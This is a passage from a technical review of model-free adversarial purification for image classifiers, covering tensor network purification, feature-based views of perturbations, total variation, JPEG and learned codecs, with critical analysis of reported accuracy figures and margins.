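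When σ is unknown, Gavish and Donoho estimate the cutoff as 2.858 times the median singular value. This works if most singular values come from noise, but in a clean photograph they come from fine detail. On a 32-by-32 channel, the rule can keep at most 16 patterns, and usually fewer, because each one has to be nearly three times as strong as the median. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers begin to lose accuracy below about rank 15, so the rule could lower accuracy on clean images.

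In *ScreeNOT*, Donoho, Gavish and Romanov (2020) extended the approach to noise that is correlated between pixels, even when the correlations are unknown. In one simulation, they hid a rank-4 matrix in correlated noise, and their method chose a cutoff that kept three of its four patterns. The fourth was too weak to recover, and an exhaustive search confirmed that keeping three was the best choice.

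Correlation between pixels therefore does not by itself make these methods fail. But Donoho and colleagues still require noise that is statistically independent of the image and has no singular values that stand out from the rest. An adversarial perturbation violates the first requirement because the attacker computes it from the image, and it also violates the second if it is striped. A method that uses only singular values cannot distinguish a strong pattern in the perturbation from a strong pattern in the image.

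### Perturbations as features

Some perturbations also contain patterns that help to classify real photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has applied the worst allowed perturbation to every image:

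average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps the classifier on ordinary images, but someone can reverse it with a small change to the image.

To test whether perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training set. They perturbed each image until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabelled it as that class. For example, a picture of a dog perturbed towards "cat" was now labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier from scratch on this set, which looks almost entirely mislabelled to a person, and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

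| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Test accuracy on an ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog has the label "cat", a classifier that learns from the visible dogs will predict "cat" for real dogs and score close to zero. The 43.7% must come from the perturbations, which contain something that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

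This is a problem for the idea of separating image from noise. Random noise contains no information about what a picture shows, so removing it loses nothing. If a perturbation contains the same patterns as real photographs of cats, a purifier that preserves those patterns in a cat photograph may also preserve them in the attacked photograph of a dog. Removing them from both would discard information that an ordinary classifier uses. However, Ilyas and colleagues did not measure the rank of these patterns, so their experiment does not show how many of them a low-rank fit would keep.

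Not every perturbation works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of network weights. They still depend on the image and the classifier, so they aren't independent noise either.

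### Average pooling as a repair

Lin and colleagues accept that adversarial perturbations are not Gaussian and try to make them Gaussian with average pooling, which replaces each 2-by-2 block of pixels with its mean and halves the image's width and height. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent random values is approximately Gaussian even if the individual values are not. They argue that repeated pooling should therefore make a perturbation look like Gaussian noise, and that squared error should then work well on the smaller image. This is why TNP starts its fit from a pooled copy.

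They offer two kinds of evidence. For the first, they took perturbations from 512 ImageNet images and compared the histogram of pixel changes with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero when distributions are identical, fell as the pooling continued.

The second test added four types of artificial noise to a single photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels: Gaussian, a mixture of two Gaussians, uniform, and a beta distribution with most of its values near the two extremes. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, and the others had the same strength relative to the image. For each type, Lin and colleagues ran the coarse-to-fine tensor-train method of Loeschcke and colleagues 100 times with average pooling and with stride sampling, which shrinks an image by keeping pixels at regular intervals. Stride sampling removed Gaussian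 noise better, but average pooling was better for the other three types.

This supports average pooling for strong random noise. But a standard deviation of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, and none of the four noise types was adversarial. The Gaussian result is also puzzling, because pooling weakens independent Gaussian noise and leaves it Gaussian, so it should have an advantage there too.

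### A Gaussian histogram is not independence

The divergence test measures only how often each pixel value occurs, so rearranging the pixels would not change the result. Sorting an image of independent Gaussian values, so that the smallest fill the leftmost column and the largest the rightmost, leaves the histogram Gaussian but turns the image into a smooth ramp from dark to light. Each column is nearly constant, so the matrix is close to rank 1 and a low-rank fit will reproduce it.

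The Gaussian shape is also the assumption that matters least. Static of ±8/255 takes only two values, so it is far from Gaussian, yet it still falls below the Gavish–Donoho cutoff. Chatterjee's result doesn't require Gaussian noise either. Both results depend on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel, which the histogram can't show.

Pooling does weaken independent noise, because values of opposite sign partly cancel. If σ is the standard deviation before pooling and ρ is the average correlation between two pixels in the same block, the standard deviation afterwards is

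σ · √((1 + 3ρ) / 4)

For perturbations that move every pixel by 8/255, the result depends on how the signs line up within each block:

| Pattern within each 2-by-2 block | Average correlation ρ | Standard deviation after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | −1/3 | 0 |
| Independent signs | 0 | 4/255 |
| Signs that tend to agree | 0.5 | 6.3/255 |
| All four pixels the same | 1 | 8/255 |

An attacker can produce the case in the last row by changing all four pixels by the same amount. Smooth perturbations come close to this. For example, one round of 2-by-2 pooling weakens the waves in Guo and colleagues' low-frequency ImageNet attack by less than 4%.

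Pooling also does not stop a perturbation from being a feature. Lin and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues as evidence that perturbations do not follow a Gaussian distribution, but the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations help predict a class, not how their pixel values are distributed. A perturbation that contains the patterns of a cat could still have pixel values that follow a Gaussian distribution.

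### How much pooling TNP does

The central limit theorem applies to averages of many independent values, but TNP's published settings provide very few. For the results in their tables, Lin and colleagues enlarge every image to 256 by 256 pixels and pool it once, to 128 by 128. A CIFAR-10 image starts at 32 by 32, so the pooled copy is still four times as wide and as high as the original.

With those settings, enlarging a 32-pixel image to 256 pixels turns each original pixel into an 8-by-8 square. If the enlargement repeats pixels, every 2-by-2 block lies inside one of these squares, so pooling mixes no original pixels. If it uses bilinear interpolation, which blends up to four neighbouring pixels, the values in each block already blend the same original pixels, and pooling brings in no others. For independent changes of ±8/255, pooling then reduces the standard deviation by only about 1%,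 compared with 50% in the argument above. The enlargement reduces it more, from 8/255 to about 5.3/255 on average.

TNP would have to pool four times, down to 16 by 16, to average even a 2-by-2 block of original CIFAR-10 pixels. Lin and colleagues say they enlarge images because small ones become unrecognisable after a few rounds of pooling, such as a CIFAR image reduced to 4 by 4. They also say that enlargement leaves enough pixels for the perturbation to mix into Gaussian noise. But the extra pixels are copies or blends of the originals, so they add no independent values to the average.

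The argument fits ImageNet somewhat better, because its images start at 224 by 224 and each pixel of the 128-by-128 copy covers about three original pixels. Three pixels are enough to weaken independent noise but still very few for the central limit theorem.

The divergence measurements used a different setting, with images enlarged to 2,048 by 2,048. The first three rounds of pooling shrink these only to 256 by 256, which is still larger than the original. If the perturbations were enlarged along with the images, any fall in divergence over those rounds is due more to the enlargement than to the mixing of original pixels.

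Another comparison by Lin and colleagues comes closer to testing whether pooling helps. On CIFAR-10, a plain quantized tensor train had 84.57% standard accuracy and 51.56% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an l∞ limit of 8/255. The coarse-to-fine method of Loeschcke and colleagues, which fits the same format starting with pooled copies and also minimises squared error, had 80.86% and 44.14%. It is unclear whether the attack took either purifier into account, but on these figures pooling with squared error was worse than no pooling.

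Pooling alone is not enough, because the fit eventually has to return to full resolution, where minimising squared error against the attacked image brings the perturbation back. TNP therefore uses ordinary squared error only for the pooled copy and a different objective for the finer stages.

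## Coarse-to-fine tensor network purification

The more faithfully a fit reproduces an attacked image, the more of the perturbation it restores. Lin and colleagues measured this by placing six tensor methods in front of the same ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, under AutoAttack with an l∞ limit of 8/255. The six include the quantized tensor ring, which is a quantized tensor train with its ends joined, and PuTT (Prolongation Upsampling Tensor Train), the coarse-to-fine method of Loeschcke and colleagues.

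| Method | PSNR on clean images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Typical gap between purified clean and purified attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor ring | 40.6 | 94.34% | 0.98% | 4.3/255 |
| Tensor train | 31.1 | 87.30% | 36.13% | 2.8/255 |
| PuTT | 29.3 | 80.86% | 44.14% | 3.2/255 |
| Quantized tensor ring | 29.5 | 83.40% | 49.41% | 2.6/255 |
| Quantized tensor train | 29.5 | 84.57% | 51.56% | 2.6/255 |
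| TNP | 29.1 | 82.23% | 55.27% | 2.4/255 |

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures, in decibels, how close a reconstruction is to the original. A PSNR of 40.6 dB corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 2.4/255, and 29.1 dB to about 9/255. The last column shows the typical pixel difference between the two purified images, calculated from the published PSNR between them.

The tensor ring is the extreme case. It reproduced clean images almost perfectly, but the classifier got only five of 512 attacked images right after purification. Even so, the ring's output typically differed from the attacked images by about 6.5/255, compared with 2.4/255 for clean images. The perturbations were therefore harder to fit than the photographs, as the argument for fitting structure predicts. The ring removed roughly half of the perturbation, but the rest still fooled the classifier. This is unsurprising,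 since the targeted attack by Jere and colleagues succeeded 99.93% of the time at 4/255 against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

Closeness to the clean image is also a poor guide to robustness. If the fitting error and the leftover perturbation are unrelated, the tensor ring's output is about 4.9/255 from the clean image and TNP's is about 9.3/255. TNP's output is then further from the clean image than the attacked image was, yet the classifier labels more than half of these outputs correctly. This is probably because blur mostly changes an image in ways that have little effect on the classifier, while even a weak leftover perturbation changes it in a direction that reduces accuracy.

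Any of these formats becomes more faithful at a higher rank, and the settings Lin and colleagues list do not include the ranks, so the table doesn't show that one format is inherently safer than another. A tensor ring with a much lower rank might do as well as the quantized tensor train.

### PuTT and the prolongation operator

TNP builds on PuTT, which Loeschcke and colleagues designed for compressing and restoring images and three-dimensional scenes. TT-SVD computes a tensor train in one pass, but only for squared error and a complete image. Gradient descent starts from random cores and adjusts them step by step, so it can also handle missing pixels or a different objective. However, it easily gets stuck in a poor solution. On a 512 by 512 pixel colour image, Loeschcke and colleagues got a PSNR of 35.0 when the random starting values had a standard deviation of 0.05, but 12.3 when the standard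 deviation was 0.5.

PuTT avoids most of these failures by starting with an easier problem. It shrinks the image by average pooling and fits a short tensor train to the small copy. It then doubles the resolution of the fit and continues fitting against a larger copy, repeating these steps until it reaches full size. A 512-pixel image might start at 64 pixels and double three times. PuTT's PSNR stayed at 36.1 as the standard deviation of the starting values varied from 0.001 to 0.5.

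The doubling step uses a prolongation operator, which performs linear interpolation directly on the cores without writing out the image. In one dimension, it keeps each value and inserts the average of each neighbouring pair, so the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 become 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3. The last value has no neighbour on its right, and the operator as Lin and colleagues print it treats the missing neighbour as zero, which gives the final 0.3. This slightly darkens one edge in each direction. Prolongation adds one core to the chain and raises the ranks, so PuTT uses TT-SVD to cut them back to the chosen maximum.

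A good coarse start greatly reduces the number of iterations needed. With four doublings, 1,024 iterations gave about the same quality as 16,000 iterations with no doublings. The benefit was much larger when most of the image was missing. With 1% of the pixels available, seven doublings raised the PSNR from 1.9 to 28.7.

Coarse-to-fine fitting also helped PuTT remove random noise, especially noise with a standard deviation above 0.2, which is more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 attack limit. Loeschcke and colleagues tested only Gaussian and Laplace noise.

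### TNP step by step

TNP keeps PuTT's coarse stage and replaces the objective at the finer levels. With the settings behind the published tables, it processes an image as follows:

1. Enlarge the image to 256 by 256 pixels.
2. Pool it once, to 128 by 128.
3. Fit a quantized tensor train with seven cores to the pooled copy by minimising squared error.
4. Apply the prolongation operator, which adds an eighth core and produces a 256-by-256 image. This image is both the starting point and the reference for the next step.
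5. Continue fitting at 256 by 256 with a new loss, then pass the result to the classifier.

A CIFAR-10 classifier expects 32-by-32 images, so TNP presumably also shrinks the result before the last step. In Lin and colleagues' notation, the settings are D = 8 (2⁸ pixels per side) and l = 1 (one round of pooling). This gives two levels, though the method allows more.

The new loss has two terms:

L = ‖x − (ŷ + δ*)‖ + ‖P − ŷ‖

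Here x is the possibly attacked image at the current resolution, ŷ is the reconstruction, and P is the reference image upsampled from the coarser level. The fitting term, ‖x − (ŷ + δ*)‖, keeps the reconstruction close to the input while allowing a difference of δ*. The reference term, ‖P − ŷ‖, keeps the reconstruction close to P.

TNP chooses the allowance by an inner maximisation:

δ* = the δ that maximises S(ŷ + δ, x), with every entry between −η and η

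S is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two image patches by average brightness, contrast and pattern:

S = (2m₁m₂ + c)(2s₁₂ + k) / ((m₁² + m₂² + c)(s₁² + s₂² + k))

m₁ and m₂ are the two patches' means, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, s₁₂ is their covariance, and c and k are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1.

The search for δ resembles PGD. It starts at zero, takes N steps of size α using the sign of the gradient, and clips the result to the limit η. TNP then takes one gradient step on the reconstruction and searches for δ again. Lin and colleagues set N to 1 and both α and η to 0.1, so each search sets almost every pixel of δ to either 0.1 or −0.1.

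### What the loss does

The effect of δ depends on a sign that Lin and colleagues leave unclear. They write S as a loss to maximise, and maximising S itself makes ŷ + δ more similar to the attacked image. But software that uses SSIM as a loss often computes 1 − S, and maximising that would make ŷ + δ less similar.

Suppose a pixel's clean value is 0.50, the attack has raised it to 0.53, and the reconstruction is currently at 0.50. This example treats the pixel on its own, although SSIM compares patches.

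- If δ increases similarity, it is +0.1. The fitting term is then smallest at 0.53 − 0.1 = 0.43, so it pushes the reconstruction away from the attacked value and past the clean one.
- If δ decreases similarity, it is −0.1, and the fitting term pulls the reconstruction up towards 0.63. Once the reconstruction passes 0.53, δ changes sign and the pull reverses. The pixel ends up hovering around its attacked value, much as it would with squared error.

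If δ increases similarity, it stops the fit from copying the attacked image, and the reference term keeps the reconstruction from drifting too far. If δ decreases similarity, only the reference term counteracts the perturbation. Lin and colleagues' explanation fits the literal reading better, since they describe δ as keeping the reconstruction from collapsing into the adversarial example. They also report that without the reference term, the reconstruction is more likely to deviate in the wrong direction.

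On either reading, δ is not an estimate of the perturbation. Its limit of 0.1 (25.5/255) is more than three times the attack limit on CIFAR-10 and more than six times the limit on ImageNet. A δ that large can also include real image detail, which may be one reason TNP loses more of a clean image than the other methods do.

Lin and colleagues print the norms in the loss without squares, which creates another ambiguity. For a fixed δ*, the loss is then the sum of the distances from ŷ to two targets, x − δ* and P. Every point on the straight line between the targets minimises this sum, so the result depends on where the optimisation starts and when it stops. It starts at P, but the listed settings omit the number of iterations and the learning rate. If the norms are squared, the only minimum is halfway between the targets. Detail present in x but absent from P, whether from the photograph or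 the perturbation, then appears in ŷ at half strength, apart from the effect of δ*.

The text and the printed algorithm also differ on what the gradient step changes. In the text, TNP adjusts the tensor-train cores, but in the algorithm it adjusts the image directly, so nothing limits the rank at the finer level.

On CIFAR-10, the reference offers little protection by itself, because pooling an enlarged image once combines few, if any, different original pixels. Any filtering at this stage must come from the rank limit or from blurring during enlargement.

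The experiments don't separate these effects. TNP's robust accuracy is 11 points above PuTT's, which suggests that the new loss helps. But Lin and colleagues show only pictures of what happens without the reference term, and they don't compare TNP with a version that keeps the reference term and drops δ, or with one that only enlarges and shrinks the image. Interpolation during enlargement can weaken independent pixel changes by about a third, so resizing alone might account for some of the robustness.

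In the published pictures, TNP removes visible traces of the perturbation that PuTT leaves in place. These pictures use different settings from the accuracy tests, with images enlarged to 2,048 by 2,048 pixels and three inner steps.

The code that Lin and colleagues promised to release on acceptance would settle most of these questions. No one appears to have independently replicated TNP's results.

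### Accuracy under l∞ attacks

Lin and colleagues tested TNP with AutoAttack on three datasets, using a perturbation limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It is unclear whether the attack included the purifier, so these figures may come from an oblivious attack.

| Dataset and classifier | Standard accuracy with TNP | Robust accuracy with TNP | Robust accuracy without a purifier |
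|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 82.23% | 55.27% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-50 | 88.3% | 73.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, robust WideResNet-28-10 | 91.99% | 72.85% | 67.73% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 62.30% | 44.34% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, robust WideResNet-28-10 | 71.48% | 44.53% | 39.18% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 65.43% | 42.77% | Not given |

The first two rows differ by 18 points, although the dataset, attack and purifier are the same and both classifiers had ordinary training. The classifier therefore mattered far more than the choice between TNP and a plain quantized tensor train. Lin and colleagues do not examine the 18-point gap, which may arise because perturbations computed for the ResNet-50 are more fragile than those for the WideResNet.

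They attribute the low WideResNet result to overfitting on CIFAR-10's limited training data, and show that the robust classifier, which was trained on extra synthetic images, does much better. The CIFAR-100 results don't fit this explanation well. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images divided among ten times as many classes, so overfitting should be at least as serious there. Yet switching to a robust classifier raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 0.19 points, or one image out of 512, compared with 90 images on CIFAR-10.

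TNP lowers accuracy on clean images less when the classifier is robust. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy falls by more than 12 points for an ordinary WideResNet, but by only 0.17 points for the robust one. This agrees with Jere and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks handle low-rank images better.

### How large the margins are

Each TNP result comes from 512 randomly chosen test images, because testing on the full sets would have taken too long. At a robust accuracy of about 55%, a sample of that size has a standard error of 2.2 points, and several of TNP's leads are no larger than that.

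| Comparison | Lead in points | Lead in images out of 512 | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNP over PuTT, CIFAR-10 | 11.1 | 57 | 3.6 |
| TNP with a robust classifier over that classifier alone, CIFAR-10 | 5.1 | 26 | 2.5 |
| TNP over a quantized tensor train, CIFAR-10 | 3.7 | 19 | 1.2 |
| TNP over the best adversarially trained classifier, CIFAR-100 | 1.7 | 9 | 0.7 |
| TNP over diffusion purification, ImageNet | 1.8 | 9 | 0.6 |

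The last column treats the two results in each comparison as coming from separate samples. The tensor methods were probably tested on the same 512 images, which makes their comparison more precise. The lead of 19 images over the quantized tensor train would be convincing, at 2.7 standard errors, if the two methods had different outcomes on 50 images, but it would be only 1.6 standard errors if they differed on 150. Lin and colleagues do not report how many images had different outcomes.

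Randomness within a defence adds further variation. In a test of diffusion purification, *ADBM* (2024) repeated an attack three times on 512 CIFAR-10 images and found a standard deviation of about one point between runs. TNP also starts each fit from a random initialization, so one run on one sample cannot establish a lead of one or two points.

The ImageNet comparison has another problem. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, explains that the diffusion figure of 40.93% comes from an attack that used gradients through the whole purifier. *DiffAttack* (2023) later reduced this figure to 28.13% with a stronger attack on the same classifier at the same limit. That increases TNP's lead to almost 15 points, but TNP has not faced the same attack. The 12.8-point drop better indicates how much a purifier's score can change when the attack improves.

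### Moving to another dataset

TNP's clearest advantage is that it works on a new kind of image without retraining. Lin and colleagues tested this by using a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 to purify images from both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 standard | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 92.16% | 67.73% | 73.85% | 39.18% |
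| Diffusion trained on CIFAR-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 38.09% | 33.79% |
| TNP with a robust classifier | 91.99% | 72.85% | 71.48% | 44.53% |

On CIFAR-100, the diffusion purifier's robust accuracy is only about four points below its standard accuracy, so it still counters the perturbation. It fails mainly because it redraws unfamiliar objects. TNP can't make this mistake because it hasn't learned what any class of object looks like.

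Lin and colleagues report that TNP leads diffusion by 6.47 points in average robust accuracy. That lead depends on the classifiers, because TNP was paired with a separate robust classifier for each dataset, while the diffusion purifier was paired with ordinary ones. When both use ordinary WideResNets, TNP averages 49.8% over the two datasets and the diffusion purifier averages 52.2%, despite failing on CIFAR-100.

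A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 would also be a fairer comparison for someone who has the data to train one. The test is most relevant when no suitable training images are available, or when a system must handle images from many sources.

### The current leaderboard

Adversarially trained classifiers have the best results for l∞ robustness on CIFAR-10. In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench, a very large WideResNet trained with 300 million synthetic images, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a standard accuracy of 93.68%. TNP's 72.85% result uses a classifier that ranked ninth on its own. By score alone, TNP would rank third with that classifier and about sixtieth with the ordinary WideResNet.

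However, RobustBench would not normally rank TNP, which makes random choices and runs an optimisation loop. RobustBench excludes defences that do either, because they often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. Because adaptive attacks take a lot of time and are hard to standardise, RobustBench explains, it uses these restrictions so that one standard attack can give mostly accurate estimates of robustness.

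The leaderboard also includes a case where AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of a model with an added processing step. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. One version scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but 73.10% under an attack with BPDA. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench records a similar drop, from 44.78% to 42.25%. A drop of that size would take TNP from 44.34% to below the CIFAR-100 leader, which has 42.67% under AutoAttack.

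Progress at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models in this category, all published between 2018 and 2024. It found that robust models' standard accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100 than that of ordinary classifiers with the same or a similar design. TNP with an ordinary WideResNet loses 12.5 and 19.6 points, so leaving the classifier unchanged does not avoid the usual loss of accuracy on clean images.

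On ImageNet, TNP scores 42.77%, about two points above the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Lin and colleagues' comparison (40.60%). But Bunzel reports an average of 46.69% for all 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard, many of which use larger or newer designs. TNP might also do better with one of those classifiers, but Lin and colleagues tested it only with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

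### Running time

TNP has to solve a new optimisation problem for every image. The single-image timings by Lin and colleagues show how the cost varies by dataset:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.002 s | 0.002 s | 0.005 s |
| Diffusion purification | 1.49 s | 1.50 s | 5.11 s |
| TNP | 12.39 s | 11.81 s | 14.10 s |

TNP takes about eight times as long as diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 but less than three times as long on ImageNet. Much of the difference arises because TNP enlarges every CIFAR image to 256 by 256 pixels, which is 64 times as many pixels as the diffusion purifier processes at 32 by 32. A smaller working size might make TNP faster on CIFAR. With only one round of pooling, a 32-by-32 image would still be 16 by 16 at the coarse level, so there would be less need to enlarge it first.

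Diffusion purification has become faster. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) described DiffPure as too slow for real-time use. *DBLP* (2025) reports 0.2 seconds per image using distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the result of many denoising steps in far fewer. On these figures, TNP on CIFAR-10 is about 60 times slower than DBLP, though the timings may come from different hardware and image sizes.

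## Smoothing, compression and untrained networks

Low rank is one way to define a simple image. Other model-free purifiers assume that neighbouring pixels are alike, that fine detail matters little, or that an untrained network will learn a picture's subject before the perturbation. Some of these methods are older and much faster than tensor fitting. Researchers have tested one of them, JPEG compression, against attacks that fully account for it.

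### Total variation minimization

Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, used it to purify ImageNet photographs. Their method keeps a random half of the pixels, as ME-Net later did, and finds the image z that solves

minimize ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here x is the attacked image, M is 1 for the kept pixels and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term keeps z close to x at the kept pixels, the second penalises z's total variation, and λ (0.03 in their tests) sets the balance between them.

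This penalty leaves edges sharp because a rise from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether it takes one pixel or ten. If the penalty squared the differences, a one-pixel rise would still add 1, but a ten-pixel rise would add only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the smoother would blur the edge.

Specks, by contrast, are expensive for their size. Raising one pixel in a flat area by h changes four differences and costs 4h. Raising a 16-by-16 square by h changes 64 differences, which comes to only 0.25h per pixel. Minimization therefore removes isolated specks and mostly leaves large areas alone. (Guo and colleagues used a variant that combines the differences along each row or column before adding them up, with a similar effect on a flat background.)

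An image can be simple when measured by total variation but complex when measured by rank, or the reverse. In a 32-by-32 square of alternating black and white rows, 992 neighbouring pairs of pixels differ, but the rank is 1. If a diagonal edge divides the square into a black half and a white half, only 62 pairs differ, but the rank is about 32. Reducing total variation therefore erases fine repeating textures that a low-rank fit keeps, but preserves slanted outlines that a low-rank fit reproduces poorly.

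With this purifier, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 30–40% of attacked images correctly, compared with 76% of clean images without it. After retraining on smoothed images, the network scored 31.4% under FGSM and 41.0–48.4% under three other attacks. Its standard accuracy was 66.3%. Both tests used oblivious attacks.

Guo and colleagues expected the method to resist better-informed attackers too, because it is random and hard to differentiate. But in the 2019 test by Yang and colleagues, BPDA cut the method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.4%.

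### JPEG and SHIELD

JPEG stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, then cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The discrete cosine transform expresses each block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. JPEG then quantizes the coefficients by dividing each one by a step size and rounding the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for high frequencies, so weak fine detail rounds to zero. Lower quality settings use larger steps.

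JPEG's effect on a perturbation depends on how concentrated the change is among the coefficients. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel of a flat grey block by 8 on the 0–255 scale. If the signs are random, each coefficient typically changes by about 8, and most of those changes round away at quality 25. If the attacker instead lightens the whole block, the entire change goes into the coefficient that represents the block's average. That coefficient moves by 64, which is two full rounding steps at quality 25, so the change survives.

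Fine stripes are an intermediate case. Lightening and darkening alternate rows by 8 gives the highest vertical frequency a coefficient of about 58. At quality 50, the standard step for that coefficient is 72, so the coefficient rounds up to a full step and the stripes survive. At quality 25, the step is 144, so the coefficient rounds to zero and the stripes disappear.

JPEG uses the same patterns for every image, whereas truncated SVD computes its patterns from the attacked image. A perturbation therefore can't change JPEG's patterns, but an attacker knows in advance which ones JPEG preserves best.

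JPEG's rounding of coefficients has no useful gradient, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) gets around this by computing the gradient as if rounding changed nothing, which is BPDA applied to a single step. Its perturbations, meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face, then concentrate in frequencies that JPEG keeps. The experiment covered only four images.

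Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, made JPEG random. Their defence compresses each 8-by-8 block at a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80, chosen at random, and takes a vote among four classifiers retrained on compressed images. The retraining means that SHIELD as a whole is not model-free. They compared it with plain filters on ImageNet, using attacks computed on the original classifier alone:

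| Defence | No attack | Carlini–Wagner | Iterative FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 71.1% | 70.4% | 60.1% | 51.1% |
| Total variation, weight 20 | 71.9% | 71.4% | 61.9% | 50.3% |
| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 59.3% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. JPEG compression at quality 100 barely changes an image, yet it restored almost all the accuracy that this attack had removed. Defeating the attack is therefore poor evidence that a purifier works, as is defeating the minimal perturbations that Cho and colleagues used.

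SHIELD did best against the two stronger perturbations, but it beat the best plain filter by only about three points, and its retrained classifiers may explain that lead. TensorShield later beat SHIELD by about five points, also under oblivious attacks.

JPEG's clearest advantage is speed. Das and colleagues compressed 50,000 ImageNet images in at most 107 seconds, or about 2 milliseconds each, while TNP takes 14 seconds per image.

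### Compression when the attacker knows about it

Recent studies compare JPEG with learned codecs, which are neural networks trained on many images to compress and reconstruct them. These fail the tests for a model-free purifier. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, placed several codecs in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. These are their results for ten-step PGD with an l∞ limit of 8/255:

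| Codec | Trained on images | Standard accuracy | Oblivious attack | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | No | 70.3% | 60.8% | 0.2% |
| Hyperprior | Yes | 78.7% | 27.2% | 0.02% |
| ELIC | Yes | 60.0% | 57.6% | 5.0% |
| HiFiC | Yes | 61.5% | 56.8% | 6.7% |
| CRDR, high realism | Yes | 61.7% | 57.4% | 21.2% |

For JPEG, the strongest attack ran the real codec forward and computed gradients through a neural network trained to imitate it. Plain BPDA left 10.0% accuracy, so even a standard adaptive attack would have made JPEG look much better than it was. The gap was larger for Hyperprior. Attacks using Hyperprior's own gradients left 78.7% accuracy, while those using gradients from the imitation network left almost none.

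CRDR did best because it fills in plausible detail, which brings it close to a generative purifier. Räber and colleagues argue that this realism gives genuine robustness. It did help at every attack strength they tried, but much of the 21.2% came from stopping the attack early. On a sample of 5,000 images, accuracy fell from 24.4% with ten attack steps to 6.5% with 400. Adding CRDR to adversarially trained classifiers made every one of them less accurate.

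A few months before *Keep It Real*, the same group reported in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) that compressing an image several times in a row made a much stronger defence. *Keep It Real* attributes most of that gain to gradients that were unhelpful to the attacker. The earlier experiments also show how much accuracy can depend on the classifier. On ten easy ImageNet classes at 8/255, JPEG kept 98% accuracy with a ResNet-50 under an oblivious attack, but only 56% with a vision transformer. When the attack used gradients through JPEG, accuracy fell to 21% and 4%, respectively.

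JPEG compression works better in some other settings. *DRIFT* (2026) attacked robot-control models by putting an adversarial patch in the camera's view. JPEG at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, and an attack that accounted for the compression raised it to only 28.7%.

A purifier also has to be the last step before the classifier. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) found that applying JPEG after an FGSM attack on CIFAR-100 raised accuracy from 23.4% to 45.9%. When the attacker changed the image after compression, accuracy was 8.5%. JPEG could not remove the later perturbation, and it had already discarded detail the classifier could have used.

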